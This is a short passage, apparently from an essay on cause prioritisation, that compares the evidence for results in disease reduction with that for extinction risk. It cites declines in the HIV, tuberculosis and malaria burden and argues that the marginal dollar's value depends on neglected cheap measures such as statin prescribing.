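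Evidence about results is much better for diseases than for extinction risk, for which nobody has a comparable record. Hay and colleagues find that the age-adjusted burden per person fell between 2010 and 2023 by 43% for HIV, 42% for tuberculosis and 21% for malaria. These declines had several causes, so they don't measure the effect of each dollar spent, but they show that large reductions are possible.

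The largest disease burdens are not necessarily the best targets either. Of the 2.80 billion DALYs, Hay and colleagues can attribute only 1.27 billion to the 88 risk factors they study, such as high blood pressure and air pollution. The value of the next dollar depends on which cheap measures people have not yet taken. In many poorer countries, for example, doctors prescribe statins to fewer than 10% of the people who could benefit from them to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Recent cuts in health aid may have left more such gaps. If so, an extra dollar for malaria or HIV could now save more healthy years than it did in 2023, even if the total burden has barely changed.
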